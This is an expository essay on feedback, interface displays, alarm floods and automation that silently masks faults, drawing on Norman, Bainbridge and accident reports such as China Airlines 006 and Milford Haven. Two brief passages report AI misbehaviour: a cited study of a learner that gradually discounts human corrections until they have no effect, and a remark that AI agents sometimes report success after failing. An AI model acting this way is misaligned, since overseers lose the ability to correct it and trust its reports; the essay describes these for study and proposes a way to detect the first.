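Misleading feedback can train people to be confidently wrong. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients. This spread the disease, and every new case seemed to confirm the doctor's intuition.

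### Explaining away every surprise

An agent can make all these comparisons and still learn nothing, if it always finds a reason to leave its model alone. A simple estimator can fall into this habit through arithmetic. When a reading differs from the prediction, a standard way to update the estimate is

new estimate = prediction + w × error, where w = model variance / (model variance + sensor variance)

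Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the model and the exhaust thermometer each have a variance of 2, the weight w is 0.5, and a reading of 107 moves the estimate from 100 to 103.5. But if the agent assumes that the furnace never changes, every reading makes it more certain, and after 100 readings its model variance has dropped to 0.02. The next reading gets a weight of about 1 percent, so a reading of 107 moves the estimate from 100 to only 100.07. Even if the exhaust stays at 107, the estimate takes another 100 readings to reach 103.5. The usual remedy is to add a little to the model variance at every step to allow for drift. If the agent adds too much, its estimate starts to follow random errors in the readings.

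An agent can also redefine what is normal. Suppose the controller recalculates its standard deviation from its last 30 errors, of which 20 were ordinary and 10 were errors of 7 degrees. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 4.4, so another reading of 107 is only 1.6 standard deviations from the prediction and no longer triggers the alarm, although the fault is still there.

People often explain away readings that contradict their model of the world. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor thought the drain pipe was hot because it was still cooling down. If so, its temperature would have kept falling, which somebody could have checked. An explanation for a surprising reading deserves more trust if it correctly predicts the next one.

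Counting surprises together also helps. If the hot pipe, the filling sump, the rising pressure in the building and the shaking pumps each had a one-in-ten chance of an unrelated, harmless cause, the chance that all four did would be one in 10,000, while one open valve would explain all four. The operators considered the signs one at a time, much as in the single-reading test, and so missed what a running total would have shown.

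In AI systems that can change how they learn, this habit could become permanent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both a reward for its task and corrections from people. If corrections tend to lower its reward, the learner may gradually give them less weight until they have no effect. It still performs well and passes familiar tests, and its updates still run. Ordinary neural networks are known to lose some of their ability to learn during long training, but Wang and colleagues have demonstrated their own mechanism only in a small artificial study. They propose giving a system a fixed set of corrections from time to time and measuring how much its behaviour changes. This can reveal that corrections have stopped working before anyone urgently needs to make one.

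## What an interface must show the person acting

People who operate machines often can't see the process they control. A refinery operator, for example, works in a control room and relies on screens to know what the plant is doing. If the screens leave out a fact that would have changed the operator's decision, even an operator with good judgement can make the wrong one.

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a refrigerator with two dials, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", each of which affected both compartments. Norman suspected that one dial set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Neither the labels nor the instructions explained this, so an owner whose milk was too warm couldn't predict what either dial would do. The temperatures also took 24 hours to settle, and by then the owner had probably forgotten which dial they had turned.

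### Two gulfs and the system image

Norman describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from what the controls allow. The gulf of evaluation separates the true state from what the person can perceive and interpret. Someone running a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow, but the two taps control hot and cold water separately. To make the water hotter without changing the total flow, the bather has to turn both taps. A single lever that moves one way for flow and another for temperature narrows the gulf of execution. A shared spout narrows the gulf of evaluation because the bather can feel the mixed water.

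In Norman's account, a person forms a goal, plans an action, specifies the movements and performs them, then perceives what happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Norman calls these seven stages an approximation. They are most useful for finding where a display fails. A sailor trying to reach a harbour may read the boat's heading easily from the compass but still have to work out whether it leads there. A chart showing the boat's course would help with this, but a larger compass would not.

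In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) describes trying to open a jammed filing cabinet by wiggling the drawer, twisting the front panel and finally hitting it, with little sign of whether any of this was helping. When the drawer opened, Norman decided that the blow had jarred the mechanism loose, but admits to having had no evidence for this, so the gulf of evaluation remained even after the repair succeeded.

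People build their internal model of a machine from what Norman calls the system image, which is everything the machine presents to them, including its knobs, displays, error messages and manual. Users never see the designer's own model, so a misleading system image will lead even a sensible user to form the wrong one. A thermostat dial looks and turns much like the knob on a gas stove, which may be one reason so many people believe the valve theory of heating. Norman thinks that expert users can usually do without a good model during routine work, but that one is essential for learning and for finding faults when something goes wrong.

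Direct manipulation can narrow both gulfs by letting people act on a picture of the thing they want to change, for example by dragging a file into a folder. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains that the picture has to behave as if it were the object itself. This works well in a text editor, where the letters on the screen are what the user is editing. A picture of a valve 200 metres away is less reliable, because it can change even when the valve has jammed.

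### Redesigning a valve indicator

In a 1968 paper on how quickly computers should reply, the IBM psychologist Robert Miller pointed out that one reply can give a user several pieces of information. If a computer reports that it has started work, the user knows that it has received, accepted and interpreted the request and is now busy, but does not yet know the resulting state. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, warns that people without feedback may not know whether a machine received their request, whether it is acting properly or whether a problem is developing. Someone controlling a continuing process also needs to know which way the state is moving, how near it is to a limit and how old the readings are.

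Suppose a valve drains a vessel in a chemical plant. On the old display, a green "OPEN" sign appears when the operator clicks "open". Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the sign shows only that the command was sent. The table shows a better design, with invented readings.

| What the operator needs to know | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Did the valve receive the command? | "OPEN" | "Command received 14:02:10" |
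| Is the valve carrying it out? | nothing | "Opening, 40%", or "Not moving" if it sticks |
| What state resulted? | "OPEN" | stem position 100%, flow through the pipe 0 m³ an hour |
| Which way is the process moving? | nothing | vessel 60% full, rising 2.5 points a minute |
| How near is the limit? | nothing | 90% limit in 12 minutes |
| How fresh are the readings? | nothing | the age of each one, with old readings in grey |

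The new display reveals a fault that a position sensor alone would miss. The valve stem has moved all the way, but nothing is flowing. Either the pipe is blocked or the stem has come away from the part that closes it. The level confirms that nothing is flowing out. The vessel holds 20 cubic metres and receives 30 an hour, or half a cubic metre a minute. If nothing leaves, the level should rise by 2.5 percentage points a minute, which is what the display shows.

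The age of a reading can change the decision. If the level reading is three minutes old, the vessel is now 67.5 percent full and the operator has nine minutes instead of twelve. If reaching the valve and opening it by hand takes ten minutes, the operator should stop the inflow at once.

A display that gave all this for every valve would be unreadable. Norman notes in *Cognitive Engineering* that extra information meant to help people evaluate a result can distract them from choosing what to do next. When the command, position, flow and level agree, the valve's status can just read "Open, draining 30 m³ an hour". The display can add the rest when they don't. The level should appear beside the valve in either case, because the operator's real goal is to keep the vessel from overflowing.

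### How quickly a display should respond

Interface designers often work to three time limits popularised by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen. Nielsen (2024), in *Time Scales of UX*, restates them:

- Within 0.1 seconds, a result feels as if the user had caused it directly.
- Within 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought.
- Within 10 seconds, users can keep their attention on the task. After that their minds wander, and they have to find their place again when the reply arrives.

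The limits come largely from Miller's *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), which covers 17 kinds of reply. Miller allowed 0.1 seconds for the response to a key press and about 2 seconds for most replies during an exchange, but 15 seconds or more for loading a program. Miller argued that people expect some response from another person within two to four seconds, and that waiting forces them to hold information in short-term memory, where it is easily lost. A delay does less harm after the person has finished a step, such as finding a number in the phone book, than in the middle of one.

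Miller expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops as delays grew longer. Once attention has wandered, a ten-second delay may be no better for some tasks than a one-minute delay. Miller was stricter than Nielsen about ten-second delays, because he thought a system with a standard delay of that length would prevent sustained problem solving.

Miller called his figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on practised users doing real work. Half a century later, Gilles Dubuc, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, traced the citations and found no experiments behind Miller's or Nielsen's numbers. In *Magic numbers* (2018), Dubuc contrasts them with a 2017 experiment by Forch and colleagues, in which 20 students used a computer mouse. The shortest delay each student could notice ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. Web Performance Calendar, which published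 Dubuc's criticism, also published a reply that cited the same result in support of Nielsen, who had written only that the limit was "about" 0.1 seconds.

The experiment supports 100 milliseconds as a rough limit but not as a guarantee. At least half the students could detect delays of 54 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond response would not have felt instantaneous to them. The limit may be about this size because, according to *Human Abilities*, a set of course notes from Calvin University, the brain tends to fuse two events that occur within about 100 milliseconds of each other. This strongly affects whether one event seems to cause the other. The limit also depends on the task. People dragging an object across a touchscreen can notice delays of 11 milliseconds or less, because the object trails behind the finger.

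The longer limits have less support, since people's patience depends on what they expect and how hard the task seems. In one experiment on web pages, people tolerated a wait of only about 2 seconds for information. Faster replies aren't always safer. In a problem-solving task, people preferred a system that replied in 0.33 seconds but made fewer errors with one that took 1.25 seconds.

A delay's effect on performance matters more for safety than whether anyone notices it. In a virtual balancing task, an extra 49 milliseconds made people perform worse, but they didn't notice the added delay until it reached 97 milliseconds. A lack of complaints from operators is therefore weak evidence that their controls respond quickly enough.

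These limits apply to the interface, since many processes can't respond that fast. A valve that takes 30 seconds to open can still have a display that acknowledges the click within 0.1 seconds, shows movement within a second or so and then reports progress. According to Nielsen's site UX Tigers, AI systems already take much longer on many tasks than the old recommendations allowed, and a task lasting a day needs a different interface from one lasting a second.

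The demand for speed can tempt designers to have an interface report success before the outcome is known. If a "file saved" message appears the moment somebody clicks, the file may still be on its way to a server that will reject it. The interface can respond just as quickly and still be accurate if it shows "Saving…" first and "Saved" only after the server confirms that it stored the file.

### Feedback by touch and sound

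People can feel and hear things while their eyes are busy. A typist knows from the click of a key that it went down, and the pilots who broke the simulator's pedals were missing a movement they would have felt in a real aircraft. People also tolerate less delay in what they feel and hear than in what they see. Miller mentions that organists had to learn to play instruments that responded 0.1 to 0.2 seconds late.

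Kaaresoja, Brewster and Lantz (2014), in *Towards the Temporally Perfect Virtual Button*, measured how much delay people accept. Participants pressed a touchscreen button that responded with a visual change, a sound or a vibration after an added delay of 0 to 300 milliseconds. They judged whether the response came at the same time as their touch and, in a separate phase, rated the button's quality from 1 to 7.

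| Response | Delay at which it seemed simultaneous | Delay at which quality ratings dropped | Recommended delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| visual change | 32 ms | 100–150 ms | 30–85 ms |
| sound | 19 ms | 70–100 ms | 20–70 ms |
| vibration | 5 ms | 70–100 ms | 5–50 ms |

A vibration that meets the 0.1-second rule can therefore still make a button seem low-quality. The experiment measured what people perceived and liked, so it doesn't show that a quicker vibration prevents mistakes. The vibration also confirms only that somebody pressed the button, not that the valve opened.

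Sound and touch are more useful for safety when they change with the state of the process. Many hospital monitors beep with each heartbeat and lower the pitch as the oxygen in the patient's blood falls. An anaesthetist can hear the trend while looking at the patient, and can also notice if the beeping stops. This works partly because there is only one sound of this kind.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire. Operators shut down part of the site but kept the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. A valve that should have drained one of the unit's vessels was shut, and liquid kept flowing in. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum designed to catch small amounts of liquid.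 The drum's outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion happened about five hours after the storm and injured 26 people, none seriously.

The control system showed the valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which investigated the accident. The screens also lacked an overview of the process. One that compared the flow into each vessel with the flow out could have revealed the build-up, as in the redesigned display. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

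In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act. Warnings about the real problem were lost among the others, many of which were unnecessary.

An alarm flood of this kind is easy to create by accident. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman criticises the practice of giving every instrument its own threshold and buzzer. Each alarm may be reasonable alone, but the parts of a plant are connected, so one blocked outlet can push dozens of readings past their thresholds. Most of these alarms add little information. If a low flow always follows a pump failure, an operator who has already seen the pump alarm learns nothing from the flow alarm but still has to read it.

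### How many alarms a person can handle

The main guidance on alarms comes from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users, and from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. They define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that a pump has started normally is therefore not an alarm, though it may belong in a log.

In steady operation, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. EEMUA warns that more than 100 in the ten minutes after a major upset will probably lead operators to abandon the alarm system. At Milford Haven, alarms averaged about 125 per operator in ten minutes.

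These figures are rules of thumb, and an average can hide periods when alarms come too fast to handle. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, but if they all arrive within one hour, the operator gets 24 every ten minutes. The difficulty of the response also matters, since ten alarms that each require a button press are easier to handle than two that each require a diagnosis.

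IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, drew similar lessons from Milford Haven. Its summary recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what one person can effectively monitor. Documenting the responses helps identify unnecessary alarms, because an alarm that requires no action can usually be removed. The summary also recommends an alarm that the refinery lacked, a critical high-level alarm on the flare drum that promptly starts removing the liquid.

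Engineers can also group alarms that share a cause, or suppress an alarm that always follows another. Both methods rely on their model of the plant. If low flow is expected after a pump failure but is also the only sign of a burst pipe, suppressing the flow alarm hides the burst. A safer design keeps suppressed alarms on a secondary list and moves one to the main list if it doesn't fit the supposed cause.

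### False alarms and ignored warnings

An accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of checks when nothing is wrong. If one in every 1,000 checks involves a real fault, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who assumes each alarm is false will be right about ten times out of eleven.

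People quickly learn how reliable an alarm is. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants a demanding task interrupted by alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms misses about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

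A similar pattern appears in hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) observed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87 percent of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99 percent of those on an ordinary ward. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so other demands on the nurses may explain part of the delay.

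Air traffic controllers seem to be an exception. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined nearly 500 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded.

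The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves, while the laboratory participants had little to go on except how often earlier alarms had been true. False alarms therefore seem to do the most harm when the operator has no quick way to check them. The redesigned valve display would show a high-level alarm beside the flow and the rising level, so the operator could tell at a glance whether to believe it.

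An alarm can also show how likely a problem is. In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested signals that used colour or speech to show this likelihood while participants kept a moving target on course. The graded signals could help people divide their attention between the target and the alarms without necessarily adding to their workload. An interface can then show a possible fault as a subtle amber mark and keep the loud alarm for cases where the evidence is strong.

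## Automation that hides trouble from its operators

Even with a good display, an operator can lose track of a process once a machine does most of the controlling. The X-29 had computers in its inner loop because no pilot could react fast enough, but engineers also automate work that people can do, such as holding an airliner level or keeping a car in its lane. The person then becomes a supervisor who sets the goal, watches the machine and takes over if something goes wrong.

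Someone supervising a task gets different feedback than someone doing it. A pilot flying by hand feels how much effort it takes to keep the wings level, while one watching an autopilot sees level wings and has to look elsewhere to find out what is keeping them level. Norman cites Shoshana Zuboff's account of a paper mill where operators used to walk the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. After automation, they sat above it in a soundproof glass room and learned less from their meters than they had from being on the floor.

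### The jobs left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, which usually includes noticing when the automation has failed and taking over from it. These are among the hardest jobs in the plant, and operators get little practice at them once the routine work is automated.

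Manual skill fades without practice, especially the feel for how large a correction should be and when to make it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Someone who once controlled the plant well but has only watched it since may be a beginner again. Such an operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Something is probably wrong when the operator is asked to take over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

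Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has to act quickly doesn't have that time.

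Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert operators to faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." And if engineers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, no person can check those decisions in real time.

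Bainbridge did not conclude that people should return to manual control. In two experiments she describes, people controlling a single loop did better by hand, but those in a busy cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot. Norman notes that airline accident rates fell as automation spread.

### How good control hides a fault

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting its effects until it is too late. Suppose the heater with an integrator, which raises its output until the room reaches the set point, can supply at most 30 degrees of warming. With 0 °C outside and a setting of 20 °C, it runs at two-thirds of its power. The burner then begins to clog and loses 1.5 degrees of capacity a week. After six weeks the room is still at 20 °C, but the heater is using 95 percent of its remaining power. If the outdoor temperature now drops to −5 °C, the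 room falls to 16 °C.

Anyone who had been watching the thermometer would think the heater had failed overnight, because the controller had been cancelling the effects of the fault without alerting anyone. This is called silent compensation. The more steadily a controller holds a state, the harder it is to detect a fault from that state. The fault shows up in the controller's effort, which rose from 67 to 95 percent in this case.

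On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next few minutes in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. Instead, it turned the control wheel to the left, which it could turn at most 22.9°.

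| Time since the engine stopped responding | Wheel angle (left) | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 1 min 55 s | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° | 100% | about 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | 22.9° | 100% | level |
| 3 min 23 s | 22° | 96% | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | 20° | 87% | 64° right |

For almost three minutes the attitude instrument showed the wings nearly level, and the heading changed by only about 4°. The wheel's position showed that the autopilot was making a correction, but the captain did not regularly check it. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and at 3 minutes 40 seconds disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. Over the next few seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the correction.

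The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, with its nose as much as 69° below the horizon. The pilots thought their attitude instruments had failed. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, after they came out of the clouds and could see the horizon. Parts of the tail had broken off, but all 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

When the autopilot reached its limit, the pilots could still have turned the wheel more than twice as far as the autopilot could, and used the rudder to balance the dead engine. The captain's training manual recommended trimming the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and holding the controls firmly when disconnecting the autopilot. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also concluded that the autopilot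 had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

### Too much automation or too little feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman used this accident to argue that the fault was automation doing its job without keeping people informed. Norman agreed with the usual description of the difficulties, but not with people who blamed such events on "overautomation". Designers leave this feedback out because the machine works without it. The automation of the time was powerful enough to take over from people, but it could not handle every abnormality or explain what it was doing, so Norman wanted it to be either simpler or more intelligent.

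Norman writes that the crew was unaware of the developing problem. But according to the NTSB, the flight engineer told the captain that the engine had failed, and they tried to restart it. They didn't know how close the autopilot was to its limit. The accident therefore supports a narrower version of Norman's argument, in which the automation hid the autopilot's remaining margin but not the engine failure.

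Another of Norman's cases comes from a captain's report to NASA in 1987. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who looked after the fuel, noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer to look out of a cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the two sides were already about 2,000 pounds (900 kg) out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance without warning the crew, who might have found out much later if the second officer had missed the gauge.

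Norman also describes an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft was coming in too low and too fast at Hyannis, Massachusetts. The first officer called out that it was low, but the captain didn't answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, rarely answered such calls and often flew low. The first officer didn't realise that the captain was probably incapacitated. The aircraft crashed, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The NTSB, as quoted by Aviation Safety Network, could not conclusively determine the cause but believed that the captain's physical condition and poor crew coordination contributed.

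The captain's habit of ignoring calls had made silence almost useless as a sign of incapacity. Suppose a healthy captain leaves 2 percent of calls unanswered and an incapacitated one never answers. One unanswered call then multiplies the odds of incapacity by 50. If the healthy captain ignores 90 percent of calls, an unanswered call multiplies those odds by only 1.1. But even ordinary crews were slow to react. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

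Norman then offers a thought experiment in which one captain hands control to an autopilot and another to a first officer who flies by hand, so neither captain is flying the plane. If an engine loses power or fuel leaks from a wing, the autopilot compensates without alerting the captain. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the captain would then look for the cause.

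This comparison is between a silent machine and a talkative colleague, but colleagues don't always speak up, and at Hyannis it was a person who stayed silent. On the China Airlines flight, the first officer told the captain that the aircraft was banking right, but only at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, when it was almost too late. Norman's thought experiment, which he planned to test in a simulator but had not yet tested, shows what good feedback would be like but doesn't show that people usually provide it.

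Norman also concedes that the information was technically available in all three cases. Autopilots of this kind move the pilots' controls, so both crews could have seen the wheel turning. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the position of the wheel despite having read the original report. In 1992 the NTSB gave a similar warning about autopilot faults that made 747s roll slowly during long cruises, when a relaxed crew might not notice in time.

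The crew's attention was therefore as much of a problem as the supply of information. By the definition used here, a turning wheel that nobody notices isn't feedback, because it doesn't reach the agent. Norman's diagnosis is still correct, but another gauge wouldn't have fixed this. The crew needed something to draw their attention to the wheel at the right moment, without adding to the many alarms that operators already face.

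Norman thought designers could easily program a machine to point out any fault they had foreseen, such as an autopilot turning the control wheel further and further. Unforeseen faults would be harder, because the machine would have to understand what the aircraft's settings implied and raise the matter as tactfully as a good colleague. Language models can now produce such remarks, but AI agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

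### Misjudging what the automation is doing

Many automatic systems have several modes, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator misjudges what the automation is doing or will do next. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, a report on work by NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, links it to several accidents in modern aircraft.

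On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew ended up too high and tried to descend faster. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude, but that altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which had been controlling the airspeed, into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are and, despite its name, does not maintain the airspeed.

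None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change of mode. At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, the correct speed, but it was still falling. The engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The airline's procedures called for the crew to abandon the approach at this point. At about 200 feet they noticed that they were low and slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

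According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interacted in this mode and when the autothrottle would switch itself back on. The NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training explained these systems poorly, and that the crew were tired. It thought a simpler design and better training could both help.

The China Airlines 747's autopilot was making larger and larger corrections, and a display showing them would have helped the crew. The Asiana 777's autothrottle had stopped controlling the airspeed, so that crew needed a clear sign that neither the pilots nor the automation was controlling it.

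Car drivers can also be mistaken about who is in control. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that a Texas driver told police the self-driving software was on when the car hit a house and killed a woman inside. The NTSB concluded that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The finding does not show what the driver believed at the time.

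### Taking back the wheel

In his 2014 talk *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman predicted that partly automated cars would be harder to supervise than aircraft. A pilot at cruising altitude may have several minutes to work out what is wrong and trains for emergencies in a simulator, while a driver may have one or two seconds and has had no such training. At 60 mph (97 km/h), a car travels about 27 metres per second.

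In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested how well drivers step in when supervising a highly reliable automated car. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in all. Each driver supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle, which then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to deal with.

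Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 percent, crashed while looking straight at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to handle it. With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 39 percent. The figure also combines both objects, and some drivers may have thought a bag harmless. Still, the result shows that a system that checks only a driver's eyes and hands can miss drivers who don't realize they have to act.

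People who do take over may also drive less well at first. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* summarises an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers avoided an obstacle either after automatic steering or while steering themselves. Those taking over from the automation strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision. Attention can also slip quickly. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* adds to the evidence that drivers pay less attention when the car does more, although it relied on ten-minute simulator drives by university students and staff.

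As automation improves, a car can therefore become more dangerous before it becomes safer. Suppose every failure the driver misses causes a crash. In the table, the 28 percent figure comes from the Volvo experiment, and the other inputs are invented.

| Automation fails once every | Driver misses | One crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1% of failures | 1,000 hours |
| 100 hours | 28% of failures | 357 hours |
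| 1,000 hours | 28% of failures | 3,571 hours |

The second car's automation is ten times as reliable as the first's, but the car crashes almost three times as often because its driver has stopped expecting trouble. The third car's driver is no better than the second's, but the automation fails so rarely that this car is the safest of the three. The second car illustrates the dangerous middle stage that worried Norman, who favoured fully automated cars.

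The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain roads without requiring hands on the wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda on a motorway at night, killing the Honda's driver. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the Ford's driver was looking at the navigation system and didn't respond to two alerts in the half-minute before the crash. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. CNN (2026) reports that neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked or steered away in either crash, and that the driver-monitoring system had missed glances away from the road.

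The NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes, and called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal performance standards. The crashes don't show how dangerous partial automation is in general, however. The NTSB also found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, so that crash might have happened even without BlueCruise. The driver of a car just ahead saw the stopped vehicles in time to swerve around them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

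Cars can also fail to warn their drivers at all. Condon reports that the regulator NHTSA has escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas. It began with crashes in which the self-driving feature did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility.

A driver may not regain awareness of the road in time to prevent a crash. People blame the driver anyway, as the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* indicates.

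### Keeping the person informed, or doing without one

The simplest remedy for silent compensation is to show operators how hard the automation is working and how much margin it has left. On the China Airlines flight, a warning at 80 percent of the autopilot's limit would have come at least 1 minute 45 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, while the wings were still nearly level. Warnings can take forms other than a buzzer. Norman suggests vibrations in a car's seat or steering wheel, or beeps that speed up as the car nears an obstacle, like those of a parking sensor. But automation can signal only the difficulty it detects, so these warnings wouldn't help if a car failed to recognise a stopped vehicle.

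Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements in the process and to fail obviously. People's performance often declines gradually under pressure, which is usually considered an advantage over machines, but she thought gradual decline in a machine makes the failure harder to spot.

An early handover gives the person time to understand the situation while the automation can still cope. It would also be safer if the automation showed what it had been correcting for, so that the pilot could continue the correction. However, handing over earlier leads to more unnecessary handovers, which may annoy people into ignoring them. It also works only if the automation can predict when it will reach its limit.

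Keeping operators active preserves their skill and their up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. She opposed adding artificial failures to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting the system. But controlling by hand takes attention away from other work. In one study she cites, pilots dealing with aircraft emergencies planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it left them free to think.

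Norman proposes that people keep making the larger decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the machine handles the precise movements. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tried a different division of labour with 31 people in a driving simulator. In one condition, participants steered, and automated steering took over only while an eye tracker showed that they were distracted. The machine therefore watched for lapses, a task people do badly. But an eye tracker would not have helped the Volvo drivers who looked at the obstacle and did nothing.

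The last option is to remove the person from the loop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential whatever it cost, and that engineers should not build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Driverless taxis provide some evidence for this option. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, had to judge from written descriptions which Waymo crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Because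 the human drivers were ordinary drivers, not people supervising automation, the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing the supervisor.

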